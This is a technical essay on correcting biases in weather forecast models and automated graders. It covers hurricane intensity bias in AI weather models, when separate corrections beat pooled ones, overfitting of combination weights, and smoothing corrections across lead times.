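The case for correction is stronger when many models err in the same direction. DeMaria and colleagues found such an error in four AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. They ran the models on the northern hemisphere's storms from May to November 2023. The track forecasts were about as good as those of the best conventional models, except that the older FourCastNet's were a little worse. But nearly every intensity forecast was too low. After three days the average error was about 40 knots, and almost all of it was bias.

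Part of the bias probably came from the training data, which understate the strongest winds. The training objective may also contribute, because developers trained the models to minimise the average error across a map. If a model puts a hurricane slightly out of position, a sharp peak of wind is penalised twice, once where the peak should be and once where the model put it, so a weaker, broader storm scores better. DeMaria and colleagues reproduced this effect with an idealised storm. They moved it 15 km every six hours and each time chose the strength and size that gave the smallest squared error against the unmoved storm. Its peak wind fell steadily, though more slowly than in the AI models.

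The center's usual way of updating a six-hour-old model run already corrects some of this bias. If the old run predicted a present wind of 70 knots and the actual wind is 90, the procedure adds 20 knots to the forecast. For the AI models, DeMaria and colleagues added the same amount at every lead time, which is in effect a single correction estimated from one observation. This helped considerably, but the models' bias grew quickly over the first two days, so a correction based on the present was too small later. The adjusted forecasts still did worse than a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour.

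DeMaria and colleagues then added the four adjusted forecasts to plain averages of conventional models. Adding all four lowered the track error by up to 11% at five days. For intensity, adding all four made the average worse at every lead time, significantly so from 12 to 60 hours, while adding any one of them made little difference. Much of the difference between adding one and adding four is simple arithmetic. Adding one model that is 20 knots too low to five unbiased models lowers the average by about 3 knots, and adding four such models lowers it by about 9.

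The experiment is good evidence that these models needed more correction before being included in an intensity consensus. It doesn't measure how much a better correction would have helped, because it didn't test one fitted separately at each lead time.

The five models that Wang and colleagues combined in *TaiJi* all tend to move cyclones too slowly, which causes the same problem for tracks. An average with positive weights that add up to one can never place a cyclone ahead of where the fastest model places it. The cyclone version of *TaiJi* avoids this limit because its weights don't have to add up to one and it learns a displacement to add to the combined position. It halved the plain average's 42 km lag at 48 hours.

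In two landfalls from that season, the plain average was more accurate when the models' errors cancelled out. For Typhoon Hagupit, some models were early and others late, so the plain average was only 14 km off at landfall. *TaiJi* reduced this to 7 km. For Typhoon Bavi, every model's track passed west of the landfall point, so the plain average was 51 km off. *TaiJi* reduced this to 37 km.

Over the whole season, *TaiJi*'s track errors were about 10% smaller than the plain average's at 36 hours and 7% smaller at 96 hours. Wang and colleagues compared *TaiJi* only with an uncorrected average, and *TaiJi* also adapts its weights to the state of the atmosphere. A much simpler correction, moving the average forward by a fixed distance at each lead time, might have achieved some of that gain.

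### Correcting forecasts weeks ahead

Bias matters even more in subseasonal forecasts (two to six weeks ahead) because small errors build up over a long model run. In *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) correct the probabilities that a model assigns to different outcomes, separately for each location, time of year and threshold.

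Suppose a model has, on average, forecast a 30% chance that rainfall at one place in early June will be below some threshold, but it has been below it only 20% of the time. The method subtracts 10 percentage points from the current forecast, then averages the result with the forecast from a second correction, a regression that also uses recent weather and the local climate.

A month of data would be far too little to estimate this many separate corrections. But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reruns its current model on the same dates in each of the previous 20 years, so Guan and colleagues have a long archive and don't need to rely on forecasts from outdated versions of the model.

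They measured skill as the improvement over a forecast that always gives the historical frequencies. For 2016 to 2024, their corrected forecasts had 26% to 38% more skill for temperature than the European Centre's own bias-corrected forecasts, and 16% to 33% more for pressure. The absolute gains are small, because forecasts this far ahead are only slightly better than historical frequencies.

The best evidence comes from a live competition in autumn 2025, where nobody could tune a method on the outcomes. Guan and colleagues' entry came first for temperature, rainfall and pressure at both lead times. For rainfall, it used only the corrected European model, but it had twice the skill of an average of six forecasting centres' models in the third week and three times the skill in the fourth. The six models already had standard bias corrections, and each on its own did worse than historical frequencies.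 Averaging them helped, though less than correcting one good model more thoroughly. Some of that advantage may have come from including recent weather in the regression, which adds information rather than correcting bias.

### Biases that change from year to year

A correction estimated from past seasons helps only if the bias persists. The National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, which human forecasters make after seeing all the models' forecasts, are useful for checking this because Cangialosi and colleagues report the average error of these forecasts as both a distance and a direction. In the Atlantic, the bias was far larger in 2025 than in the previous five years. The last column shows the bias that would have remained after subtracting the old bias, taking direction into account.

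| Lead time | Bias in 2020–24 (nautical miles) | Bias in 2025 | Left after subtracting the 2020–24 bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 48 h | 4 | 23 | 22 |
| 72 h | 8 | 35 | 29 |
| 96 h | 7 | 57 | 52 |
| 120 h | 11 | 120 | 109 |

The five-day bias estimate for 2020–24 comes from 531 forecasts, a large sample for hurricanes, but subtracting it would have removed less than a tenth of the bias in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 bias from the 2026 forecasts would be even riskier, because that estimate comes from 64 forecasts of a few storms. In the eastern Pacific, the five-day bias changed from 26 nautical miles towards the east-southeast in 2020–24 to 33 towards the south in 2025. Subtracting the earlier bias would have left a bias of 34 nautical miles in 2025, slightly more than making no correction.

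Some biases do last. Official five-day intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific were 5.6 knots too low on average in 2020–24 and 5.7 knots too low in 2025. At lead times up to three days, the bias in 2020–24 was never more than 0.6 knots in either direction. This pattern is well suited to a separate correction for each lead time. Adding 5.6 knots to the five-day forecasts for 2025 would have removed almost all of their bias, while a single correction averaged over all eight lead times would have added only 0.8 knots.

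The gain would still have been modest. The average error at five days was 13.8 knots, and most of it was random. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, removing the bias would have lowered the average to about 13 knots. The same correction would have worked poorly in the Atlantic, where five-day forecasts went from an average of 1.6 knots too low to 8.8 knots too low.

### Corrections that made forecasts worse

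With finer settings, a new case is more likely to have no precedent. Trabing, Musgrave and colleagues (2022), in *Intensity Bias and Uncertainty Scheme (IBUS)*, corrected two statistical models that predict changes in a storm's intensity. They estimated a bias for each lead time and size of predicted change, so forecasts that a storm would strengthen by 13 to 17 knots, for example, had their own correction. They tested the scheme on each season from 2010 to 2019 after fitting it to the other nine.

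The corrections made little difference at short lead times, and the results varied from year to year. At long lead times they had a larger effect and helped overall, but they made some seasons much worse. Two forecasts out of ten years were enough to spoil the 2017 result. Both predicted that a storm would weaken by 55 knots in 132 hours. No other season had a forecast like that, so the scheme had no matching errors on which to base a correction. In such cases, it groups the most extreme 3% of forecasts at each end and gives every forecast in a group the same correction, which caused large errors here.

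More flexible methods can overcorrect even when they have plenty of similar cases. In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026) tested six ways to improve the average storm track from an ensemble, a set of runs of one model from slightly different starting points. They used 138 storms from 2016 to 2024, all of which reached category 4 or 5. One method used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict how far and in which direction to move the average track.

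| Change in track error | 0–48 h | 54–96 h | 102–144 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the average using boosted trees | +13% | −23% | −9% |
| Drop the fifth of runs with the worst past record | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Drop the fifth of runs farthest from the others | −8% | −13% | −16% |

The boosted trees had the largest gain in the table, but they made between 59% and 68% of cases worse, depending on the ensemble. They helped when the runs disagreed widely, but when the runs agreed closely, the average was already good and correcting it raised the error by 22%, possibly because the trees were fitted to all the lead times together. Typical errors range from about 30 km at the start to more than 700 km after six days, so the long lead times may have had the most influence on the fit and made the early corrections too large.

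The most consistent method removed the runs farthest from the rest of the current forecast, without using past errors. Dropping runs with a poor record barely helped, but this is weak evidence about whether past records are useful for separate models. Runs in one ensemble often differ mainly by random changes to their starting conditions, so a run that did badly last year is not especially likely to do badly again.

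### A new model without a track record

The biggest improvement in 2025 came from Google DeepMind's AI weather model, not from correcting forecasts or averaging several models. In its first season at the center, it had smaller Atlantic track errors than HCCA at every lead time except five days. Its 72-hour error was 66.5 nautical miles, 24% below HCCA's. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day error was 30% below HCCA's. These margins are larger than HCCA's lead over the plain averages. The model also avoided the severe weakness of the earlier AI models, beating the plain average for Atlantic intensity from 24 to 96 hours.

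The model had no past seasons at the center from which to estimate a weight or a correction. CIRA is a research institute at Colorado State University that works with the center. In April 2026, its *Weekly Report* (2026) described work on adding the model to both the plain averages and HCCA. By June, TVCA included the model but HCCA still did not.

In September, Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reported that the model was ahead of the official forecasts and all other public track guidance in the Atlantic and Pacific. The comparison used verification data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. In October, Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) described another success with Hurricane Isaias.

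Forecasters now have a season of errors from which to estimate a correction, but by September Google was already running an experimental new version of the model, whose biases may be different. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the company was making its cyclone model open source, which should make it easier for others to rerun it on old storms. Those reruns would quickly provide more errors for estimating the correction, but the model would look more accurate on any storms Google used in training than it will be on new ones.

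The center will probably publish its full 2026 comparison of HCCA and TVCA after the season; it published the last one at the end of March. If the two averages kept the same member models as in June, the 2026 comparison will be even less useful for judging correction than the 2025 one, because only the plain average will have included the best new model.

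## When does a separate correction cost more than it saves?

Correcting each setting separately brings scores closer to the truth than a single correction does when every setting has more than σ²/τ² calibration cases. Here σ² is the variance of the evaluator's random error on one case, and τ² is the variance of its bias between settings. With fewer cases, the random error in the estimated biases is larger than the differences in bias between settings, so a single correction is more accurate.

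To derive this, take an evaluator with n calibration cases in each of C settings, and suppose that its random errors are independent and have the same variance everywhere. Its average error in one setting is its bias there plus the average of n random errors. Subtracting this removes the whole bias but adds the averaged random error, which has variance

**σ²/n**

A single correction averages over all nC cases, so it adds less random error. But it removes only the evaluator's mean bias, and each setting keeps its own departure from that mean. The remaining error variance, averaged over the settings, is

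**τ²(1 − 1/C) + σ²/(nC)**

In the first example, τ described only English and Swahili. In this formula, it describes all the settings the evaluator might face, and the C settings are a sample of them. The factor (1 − 1/C) arises because departures in a sample vary slightly less around their own mean than around the mean of all settings.

The separate correction is better if σ²/n is the smaller amount. Subtracting σ²/(nC) from both sides leaves (σ²/n)(1 − 1/C) on one side and τ²(1 − 1/C) on the other, so the factor cancels and the condition is

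**n > σ²/τ²**

Adding languages makes a single shared correction less noisy, but it doesn't change how many cases each language needs before a separate correction is better.

Economists who forecast for many countries or companies at once face the same choice, because they can fit one model to all of them or a separate model to each. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) finds that the better choice likewise depends on how much the countries or companies differ and how long their records are. A single model is clearly better when the records are very short and the countries or companies are much alike.

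Separate corrections to daily temperature forecasts need only a few days of data before they remove as much error as they add. If a model's random error is 2 degrees and its bias varies by 1 degree between stations, four independent days are enough. This helps explain how weather forecasters can estimate nearly a million separate corrections from 12 days of data.

### A grader that marks answers pass or fail

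Pass/fail grading is much noisier. Suppose a grader is wrong on 16% of items. Its error is +1 when it passes an answer that should fail, −1 when it fails one that should pass, and 0 otherwise. The average squared error is 0.16, and σ² is 0.16 minus the square of the bias. σ² ranges from 0.134, if every mistake is a false pass, to 0.16, if the two kinds of mistake are equally common, so 0.16 is close enough for a rough calculation.

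| Between-setting spread (τ) | Break-even cases per setting |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 16 |
| 5 percentage points | 64 |
| 2 percentage points | 400 |

Halving the spread quadruples the number of items with known answers needed to break even. For ten languages and a spread of 2 points, that number is 4,000.

The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error that remains in the grader's pass rate, in percentage points. The figures are for a hypothetical case with ten languages, a spread of 5 points, and a grader that passes 5 points too many answers overall.

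| Calibration cases per language | No correction | Single correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

With 16 cases per language, separate corrections are worse than no correction. A single correction for all languages is useful with the same data because it draws on 160 cases. More data hardly improve it, since most of its remaining error comes from differences between languages.

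Grading more new answers doesn't help with any of this. Even if a grader marked 10,000 answers in Swahili, a correction estimated from 16 cases would still typically leave the Swahili pass rate off by 10 percentage points.

The break-even point is an average over settings, and one language may need its own correction with far fewer calibration cases. If the grader is off by 20 points in Swahili and about right everywhere else, a separate correction for Swahili starts to reduce error after about four cases (0.16 divided by 0.2²). But it is hard to know beforehand that Swahili is the exception. Even if the bias were the same in all ten languages, with 16 calibration cases each, the most extreme of the ten estimates would typically be about 17 points from the average by chance. Correcting only the languages that look worst will therefore often mean correcting noise.

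The error on the calibration cases doesn't show whether a correction will reduce accuracy on new cases. If an evaluator has no bias and someone subtracts its average error over four cases, the mean squared error falls by a quarter on those four cases but rises by a quarter on new ones.

### Corrections that rescale, and biases that don't last

Tippett, Barnston and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical correction of tropical Pacific sea surface temperature forecasts*, derive a similar condition for a correction that multiplies a forecast instead of shifting it. They measure forecasts and observations as departures from normal, and suppose that the observation equals a times the forecast, plus random error. The best multiplier is then a, and estimating it from n years raises the squared error of new forecasts by a fraction 1/n. The correction is worthwhile when

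**(a − 1)²σₓ² > σ²/n**

where σₓ² is the variance of the forecasts. The left side is the error from leaving the forecasts alone, and the right side is the error from estimating a.

If forecasts vary as much as observations do, a true multiplier of 0.8 is worth estimating only with more than 9 years of data, and one of 0.9 only with more than 19. Most forecasting systems of the time had about 20 years of data. With a record that long, an unnecessary correction that estimates one multiplier adds only about 5% to the squared error, but the increase becomes large when a method estimates many.

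Both conditions assume that the bias is the same when the correction is used as it was during calibration. Let p be the correlation between an evaluator's departures in the two periods. If the spread stays the same, the break-even becomes

**n > σ² / [τ²(2p − 1)]**

For the grader with a spread of 5 points, a correlation of 0.75 doubles the break-even point from 64 cases to 128. At 0.5 or below, a full separate correction never beats a single correction, however many cases there are, because it adds at least as much outdated bias as the current bias it removes. Hurricane track biases that change from one season to the next may be of this kind.

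### Why the count can overstate the data

The n in these formulas counts independent cases. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to share an error, and so do a grader's verdicts on four rewordings of one prompt. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average.

If the cases come in groups of k, and errors within a group have correlation ρ, then

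**effective n = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

If 64 test items come from 16 prompts, each worded in four ways, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same prompt, they are equivalent to about 26 independent items. A grader that needs 64 independent items would therefore need 160 items of this kind, made from 40 prompts. Rewording the original 16 prompts more times could never be enough, because even unlimited rewordings would be equivalent to at most 32 independent items.

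For daily data, where each error resembles the previous day's, a common approximation for the number of independent days in an n-day window is n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between consecutive errors. At r = 0.5, a 40-day window holds about 13 independent days.

Dependence between settings instead lowers the break-even. Developers of multilingual tests often translate the same prompts into every language, and a prompt that confuses a grader in English may confuse it in Swahili too. When the same errors recur in each language, a single correction gains less from pooling the languages, while separate corrections are as accurate as before. If the errors on translations of one prompt have correlation ρ, the break-even falls to (1 − ρ)σ²/τ², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 64 cases to 32.

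### Correcting a consensus

When evaluators are weighted equally, correcting each one before averaging gives the same result as correcting their average, so the rule for one evaluator also applies to a consensus. The rule then depends on the random error of the average and how much the average's bias changes between settings. Averaging can reduce either one, depending on whether the evaluators' errors are correlated.

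Suppose m evaluators each have the same σ and τ and score the same calibration items. Let r be the correlation between two evaluators' random errors on an item, and q the correlation between their departures across settings. The break-even is then

**n > (σ²/τ²) × [1 + (m − 1)r] / [1 + (m − 1)q]**

For five graders that would each need 64 cases alone, this gives:

| | Random errors independent | Random errors correlated at 0.5 |
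|---|---|---|
| Departures independent | 64 | 192 |
| Departures correlated at 0.5 | 21 | 64 |
| Departures identical | 13 | 38 |

When everything is independent, the break-even point is the same as for one grader, but separate corrections gain much less beyond it. One grader may be too lenient in Swahili while another is too strict, so a typical departure of 5 points shrinks to about 2.2 in the average of five graders, which may be small enough to ignore.

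Graders' random errors are often correlated, because graders tend to misjudge the same ambiguous items. Their calibration errors are then in the same direction and don't average out, which triples the break-even in the top row. Weather models can have correlated errors too. At the correlation of 0.58 typical of Woodcock and Greenslade's wave models, the break-even for five models with independent departures would be 3.3 times as large as with uncorrelated random errors.

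Giving each grader different calibration items would make their errors more independent, but it is rarely a good way to use a limited number of items. If 100 items have known answers, splitting them among five graders leaves each with 20. Having every grader score all 100 is at least as good whenever the correlation between their errors is below one, and five times as good if the errors are independent.

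Separate corrections are easiest to justify when all the evaluators share a bias that changes between settings, because averaging their scores doesn't remove it. Correction can remove it if the calibration answers are right, and correcting the shared bias takes fewer calibration cases than correcting any one evaluator.

### Why weights cost more than biases

Many systems go on to estimate how much weight each evaluator deserves. Bates and Granger found the best weights in 1969, and Liu and Vasnev restate them as

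**w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)**

Here Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the evaluators' errors, and ι is a column of ones. Five evaluators have five biases, but their Σ contains 15 different numbers. If each of ten settings has its own weights, there are 150 variances and covariances to estimate.

Weighting evaluators by their accuracy often gains little over weighting them equally. If two unbiased evaluators have independent random errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12 points, the best weights are 59% and 41%, which give the average an error variance of 59. Equal weights give 61, only 3% more, because moderate changes from the best weights have little effect on the variance.

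Estimating the one free weight by least squares raises the squared error by a fraction of about 1/n, where n is the number of cases, just as Tippett and colleagues' multiplier does. A gain of 3% therefore takes about 30 cases to offset the added error. More evaluators mean more free weights, and the added error grows in proportion to the number of weights. A bias, by contrast, adds its full square to the squared error. If the average of these two evaluators were 3 points too high, its squared error would rise by 9, and a correction would reduce the error overall after about seven cases.

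This arithmetic explains much of what Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, that estimated weights repeatedly do worse than plain averages. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that estimated weights can vary so much that they are often farther from the best weights than equal weights are. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes their result as showing that a plain average can do better than estimated weights if the best weights are nearly equal.

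Estimation error is only half of the explanation, because a large enough gain from using the best weights instead of equal ones would make up for it. Graham Elliott worked out in 2011 how large that gain could be, and the review *Forecast combinations* summarises his finding that it is often too small to offset the estimation error. *From Many Models, One* (2025) reports Elliott and Liao's further finding that, for error patterns like those in real data, the best weights may gain little over equal ones even when they don't have to be estimated.

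Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the puzzle comes from how researchers usually produce and test combined forecasts, rather than from the weights. The usual tests have little power to detect a real improvement, so researchers keep the plain average by default. More efficient estimation, where it is feasible, avoids the problem. The tests' low power is a good reason not to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". It is less useful for explaining why fitted weights sometimes do visibly worse on new data, as has happened several times in weather and climate forecasting.

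These findings are not a reason to avoid correcting bias. The formula for the best weights assumes unbiased forecasts, and so does Elliott and Liao's analysis. Liu and Vasnev point out that their correction, which uses the latest forecast errors, can improve a combination whatever its weights are. Someone who fully accepts the puzzle can still subtract biases and then weight all evaluators equally.

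### What happened when forecasters fitted more

Siegert and Stephenson (2019), in *Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination*, combined six climate models that forecast Pacific Ocean temperatures five months ahead. Using about 30 years of data, they predicted each year's temperatures with weights estimated from the other years.

| Method | Range of weights | Mean squared error on omitted years |
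|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.16 for every model | 0.281 |
| Unrestricted regression | −0.16 to 0.66 | 0.330 |
| Weights held close together | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.277 |

Unrestricted regression had the smallest error on the data used to fit it and the largest on the omitted years, 17% above equal weighting. The rule of 1/n per coefficient predicts almost exactly this increase. Equal weighting estimates one multiplier shared by all six models, so the regression has five more coefficients, and 5/30 is 17%. The rule assumes that equal weights are right for these models, so some of the agreement may be luck.

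The clearest demonstration of overfitting uses forecasts designed so that equal weights were correct. An earlier study of the Canadian ensemble had used Bayesian model averaging, which places a bell curve around each bias-corrected forecast and adds the curves using estimated weights. On any given day, most of the 16 forecasts got no weight, and the most heavily weighted forecasts changed from day to day. Hamill (2006), in *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System”*, suspected that the method was fitting noise, since it had only 25 to 80 days of data.

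To check, Hamill used 14 runs of a single American model that differed only in small changes to their starting conditions, so no run should have been better than another. He made four-day temperature forecasts for a point near Montreal, with 8,355 test cases over 23 years, and scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than the historical climate and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
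|---|---|---|
| Previous 40 days | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 22 years, same season | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The method had to estimate 14 weights and the width of the curves from 40 days of data. As the fitting procedure ran longer, it matched those 40 days better but new days worse. Hamill adds that the 40 days may contain fewer than 40 independent cases.

The equal-weights column is just as relevant to bias correction, because those forecasts still needed a regression to correct the average of the runs. They too scored lower with 40 days than with 22 years. The short record apparently lowered scores about as much through the simpler estimates as through the weights. The test doesn't show whether unequal weights would help with evaluators that do differ, because these 14 didn't.

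Climate models do differ, and regression has struggled with them too. Kharin and Zwiers (2002) compared several ways of combining them. The most successful of their more sophisticated methods simply averaged the models and then fitted that average to the observations, using one coefficient instead of one per model. A regression on all the models at once failed with records of 20 to 30 years. *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression* (Peña and van den Dool, 2008) describes these results and then tests nine models of tropical Pacific temperatures over 21 years.

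Peña and van den Dool first subtracted each model's bias, separately for each starting month and lead time, and then compared ways of weighting the models. Unrestricted regression again did best on the data used to fit it, but it did worse than most of the individual models on years left out of the fit.

The experiment also shows the harm that bias correction can do by itself. Each bias estimate came from 18 years of data, and the models' measured skill fell by several points when those years excluded the test year. One of the nine models, a statistical one, had no average bias by construction. Correcting it anyway subtracted a random number and lowered its measured skill.

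Simpler corrections aren't always better, though. In *Best Practices for Postprocessing Ensemble Climate Forecasts. Part I*, Sansom, Ferro and colleagues (2016) tested 42 corrections with 11 training lengths, from 9 to 49 years. They used a Canadian climate model's forecasts of the coming year's average temperature and estimated every correction separately for each box on a global grid. The most elaborate correction had five parameters: a constant shift, a multiplier, a linear trend and two that describe the forecast's uncertainty.

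Forecasts without the constant shift, which is ordinary bias correction, scored far worse than all the others. A trend helped only with more than about 20 years of data. A single constant estimate of the uncertainty did better than any estimate based on how widely the model's runs varied. These results favour simpler corrections, except that adding the multiplier consistently beat the constant shift alone.

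The multiplier helped most where the model had little skill, because it shrank towards zero there and moved the forecast towards the historical average. An extra parameter can evidently be worth estimating from a short record if it limits the error a bad forecast can cause. The evidence for including the trend is weaker. It improved forecasts in nearly 75% of grid boxes in the main test, but in only 45% when Sansom and colleagues checked it against a different temperature dataset over a shorter period.

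### Larger archives and tighter limits

The obvious remedy for all these failures is more data. Weather centres can get it by running a current model on past dates, which is how Hamill got his 22 years. *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets* reports that small training sets were adequate for short-range temperature and light rain, while large ones were particularly helpful for temperature at longer lead times and for heavy rain. Heavy rain is rare, so a short record contains few examples of it.

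According to the slides for *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues*, correcting gross bias provided about 60% of the benefit for temperature forecasts at short lead times and 70% at longer ones, even with a large archive. More elaborate adjustments provided the rest.

More data can make weights worthwhile too. Weigel concludes in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* that weights based on past performance can add skill to a combination of climate models if there is enough training data. There must also be something to gain from weighting. The Bank of Canada's *The Accuracy of Short-Term Forecast Combinations* (2013) found that unequal weights tended to improve forecasts of economic growth when the models' forecasts differed substantially.

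If no archive exists, it may be possible to simulate one. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes a neural network trained on artificial time series, each of which mixes the outputs of two standard forecasting models in known proportions. The network learns to estimate the proportions, so it doesn't have to rely on the real series alone. How well this works will depend on how closely real data resemble the simulations, and a grader's mistakes are probably harder to simulate than a time series.

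The other response is to limit how much the data can change the estimates. Siegert and Stephenson's third method lets the weights differ but assumes that they typically lie within about 0.1 of a common value. This removed all of the damage from unrestricted regression and did 1% better than equal weights, a margin that Siegert and Stephenson say could easily be chance. Partial pooling applies the same idea to biases by pulling the estimate for each setting towards the evaluator's overall bias.

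Peña and van den Dool tried both replies together. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, and in some versions for weights that differ from those of a plain or skill-based average. With only the 21 years of data at each grid point, four versions beat the plain average in 42% to 54% of the 24 combinations of starting month and lead time, about what chance would give. They then fitted the weights to every individual model run instead of each model's average, and added data from the eight neighbouring grid points. With these changes, the same four versions beat the plain average in 75% to 92% of the combinations.

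The improvement was consistent but small. Nearly all of it was in the western Pacific, where some models were much worse than others and the regression could give the worse ones less weight. In the central and eastern Pacific, all the models did well after bias correction, and the weights made little difference.

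## How can test settings share information?

Using one correction for every setting treats an evaluator's bias as the same everywhere, while estimating each correction separately makes no use of data from the other settings. Most real biases are similar across settings but not identical. A weather model's bias at 48 hours is usually close to its bias at 36 and 60 hours, and a grader that is lenient in nine languages is probably lenient in the tenth. Estimates that use this similarity are less noisy than separate ones, and they can still differ between settings. Forecasters can fit a smooth curve when settings have a natural order, as lead times do, and statisticians use partial pooling for settings without one, such as languages.

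### Fitting a curve across lead times

If a model's bias grows steadily with lead time, a straight line describes it with two numbers, however many lead times there are. Tippett, Trenary and colleagues (2018), in *Sources of Bias in the Monthly CFSv2 Forecast Climatology*, set out the choice for forecasts months ahead. A separate estimate for one lead time, averaged over N past years, has variance σ²/N. A line draws on the cases from every lead time. If there are L lead times with independent random errors, the standard regression formula gives the line's variance at lead time ℓ as

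**(σ²/N) × [1/L + (ℓ − ℓ̄)² / Σ(ℓ − ℓ̄)²]**

where ℓ̄ is the average lead time. With eight equally spaced lead times, the line is as precise in the middle as a separate estimate from nearly eight times as much data. At either end, it is as precise as one from 2.4 times as much. The ends gain less because they have neighbours on only one side, which is unfortunate for hurricane forecasters, whose five-day forecasts have the fewest past cases.

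The real gain is smaller, because errors at neighbouring lead times are correlated. A forecast that lags behind the storm at 48 hours will probably still lag at 60, and fitting a line doesn't reduce an error that all the lead times share.

A straight line also adds error if the bias doesn't follow it. For example, a hurricane model that predicts the westward drift well but the turn badly has a bias that stays small for days and then grows quickly. Local linear regression works better here because it fits a new line around each lead time and gives the nearest cases the most weight. A very wide neighbourhood produces the ordinary straight line, while a very narrow one produces nearly separate estimates for each lead time. Tippett and colleagues used a width of 15 days for forecasts up to nine months ahead.

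### How a smooth correction jumped by 5°C

Tippett and colleagues audited the bias correction for a US seasonal model, the Climate Forecast System, version 2. Users subtract the model's average forecast for the same time of year and lead time, which removes its bias and leaves a departure from normal. The averages come from reruns of the model on past dates. These reruns start only every fifth day, but live forecasts start every day, so the model's operators needed a curve to estimate the averages for the days in between.

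The published averages appear to come from nine separate fits, one for each of the first nine full calendar months after the start date. Each fit was a sum of yearly and daily waves in the start date, with 63 parameters. Using this method, Tippett and colleagues reproduced the published values for Pacific Ocean temperatures almost exactly.

Two forecasts of the average temperature in March, one started at 18:00 on 31 January and the other six hours later, should have nearly identical averages over past years. But March is the second full month after the 31 January start, while the operators count it as the first month after the 1 February start, so the two averages came from different fits. In some parts of the United States, they differed by more than 5°C.

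Separate fitting made the jump possible, but the jump was large because the fitted curve was unsuitable. In the first-month fit, the month being forecast switches from February to March when the start date passes from January to February. The curve is a sum of smooth waves, which can't follow a sudden step, so it moves gradually from February's value to March's. On 1 February, its value for March was still partly a February value and was up to 5°C too cold. The second-month fit blended March with April in the same way and was up to 2°C too warm.

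Tippett and colleagues' first replacement used a straight line in lead time whose slope and height varied with the month being forecast. It matched the past averages better with 162 parameters than the original did with 567. Small jumps remained because the method still used nine separate fits. Local linear regression, fitted to all the lead times for a given month together, reduced the jumps further.

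For March 2017, the published averages made the forecast from 31 January look much colder than the one started six hours later, though the forecasts had changed little. With local regression, the two nearly agreed and their errors were smaller. One month is too little data to tell how much local regression improves accuracy on average, but the cause of the failure is general. Smoothing helps only along a variable in which the bias changes gradually, which here was true of lead time but not of start date.

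### One model for all lead times, or one for each

Many forecasters correct their forecasts with regressions or neural networks, which estimate far more than one bias. They can train a separate model for each lead time, or a joint model that takes the lead time as an input. A joint model can correct each lead time differently, but it uses all the data to learn what the lead times have in common.

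Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, tried both approaches on temperature forecasts for 122 European stations at 20 lead times. They trained the networks on 2017 data and tested them on 2018 data. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the mean absolute error to probability forecasts. Lower scores are better.

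| | Training year | Test year |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecasts | 1.1749 | 1.1981 |
| One joint network | 0.8558 | 0.9485 |
| One network per lead time | 0.8244 | 0.9645 |
| One network per station | 0.8910 | 0.9570 |

The networks for single lead times fitted the training year 4% better than the joint network but predicted the test year 2% worse, which is consistent with overfitting. Each was trained on about one twentieth of the data, or roughly 47,000 forecasts, but these cover only 365 days, and nearby stations have similar weather on any given day.

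The test isn't fully controlled, because the inputs differed slightly and Baran and Mihalina averaged ten trained copies of the joint network but only five of each separate one. The station networks had even less data than the lead-time networks and still did better on the test year. They were also much simpler, so it's unclear whether simplicity helped them or whether stations differ from one another more than lead times do.

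A joint fit can also do harm at some lead times, as may have happened with the boosted trees that overcorrected short-range hurricane forecasts.

With enough data, separate and joint corrections perform about equally well. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, forecast the chance of strong gusts at 170 German stations up to 21 hours ahead. Combining 19 lead times and two daily model runs gave the joint network 38 times as much training data as each separate network. The separate networks already had about 83,000 or 324,000 examples each, depending on the training period, and the joint network was only slightly better. Primo and colleagues judged that the gain did not justify the more complex training. With the longer period, training and forecasting took 48 hours instead of 24.

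Joint fitting helps more when records are short. Shrestha, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Multi lead time parameter inference for post-processing precipitation forecasts*, corrected rainfall forecasts for two Australian river catchments using 3, 6, 12 or 24 months of data. They had noticed that the correlation between forecast and observed rain falls steadily with lead time, so they fitted that decline once instead of estimating a correlation for each lead time. The joint method was more accurate and less biased than separate fitting with the shorter records, and performed about as well with long ones.

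In *Lead time continuous statistical post-processing of ensemble weather forecasts*, Wessel, Ferro and Kwasniok (2023) likewise found that separately fitted parameters changed smoothly with lead time. They replaced these parameters with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. In the full study (2024), they tested joint models on a simplified simulation of the atmosphere and on the UK Met Office's temperature and wind forecasts. The joint models performed about as well as separate ones, and better when data were scarce.

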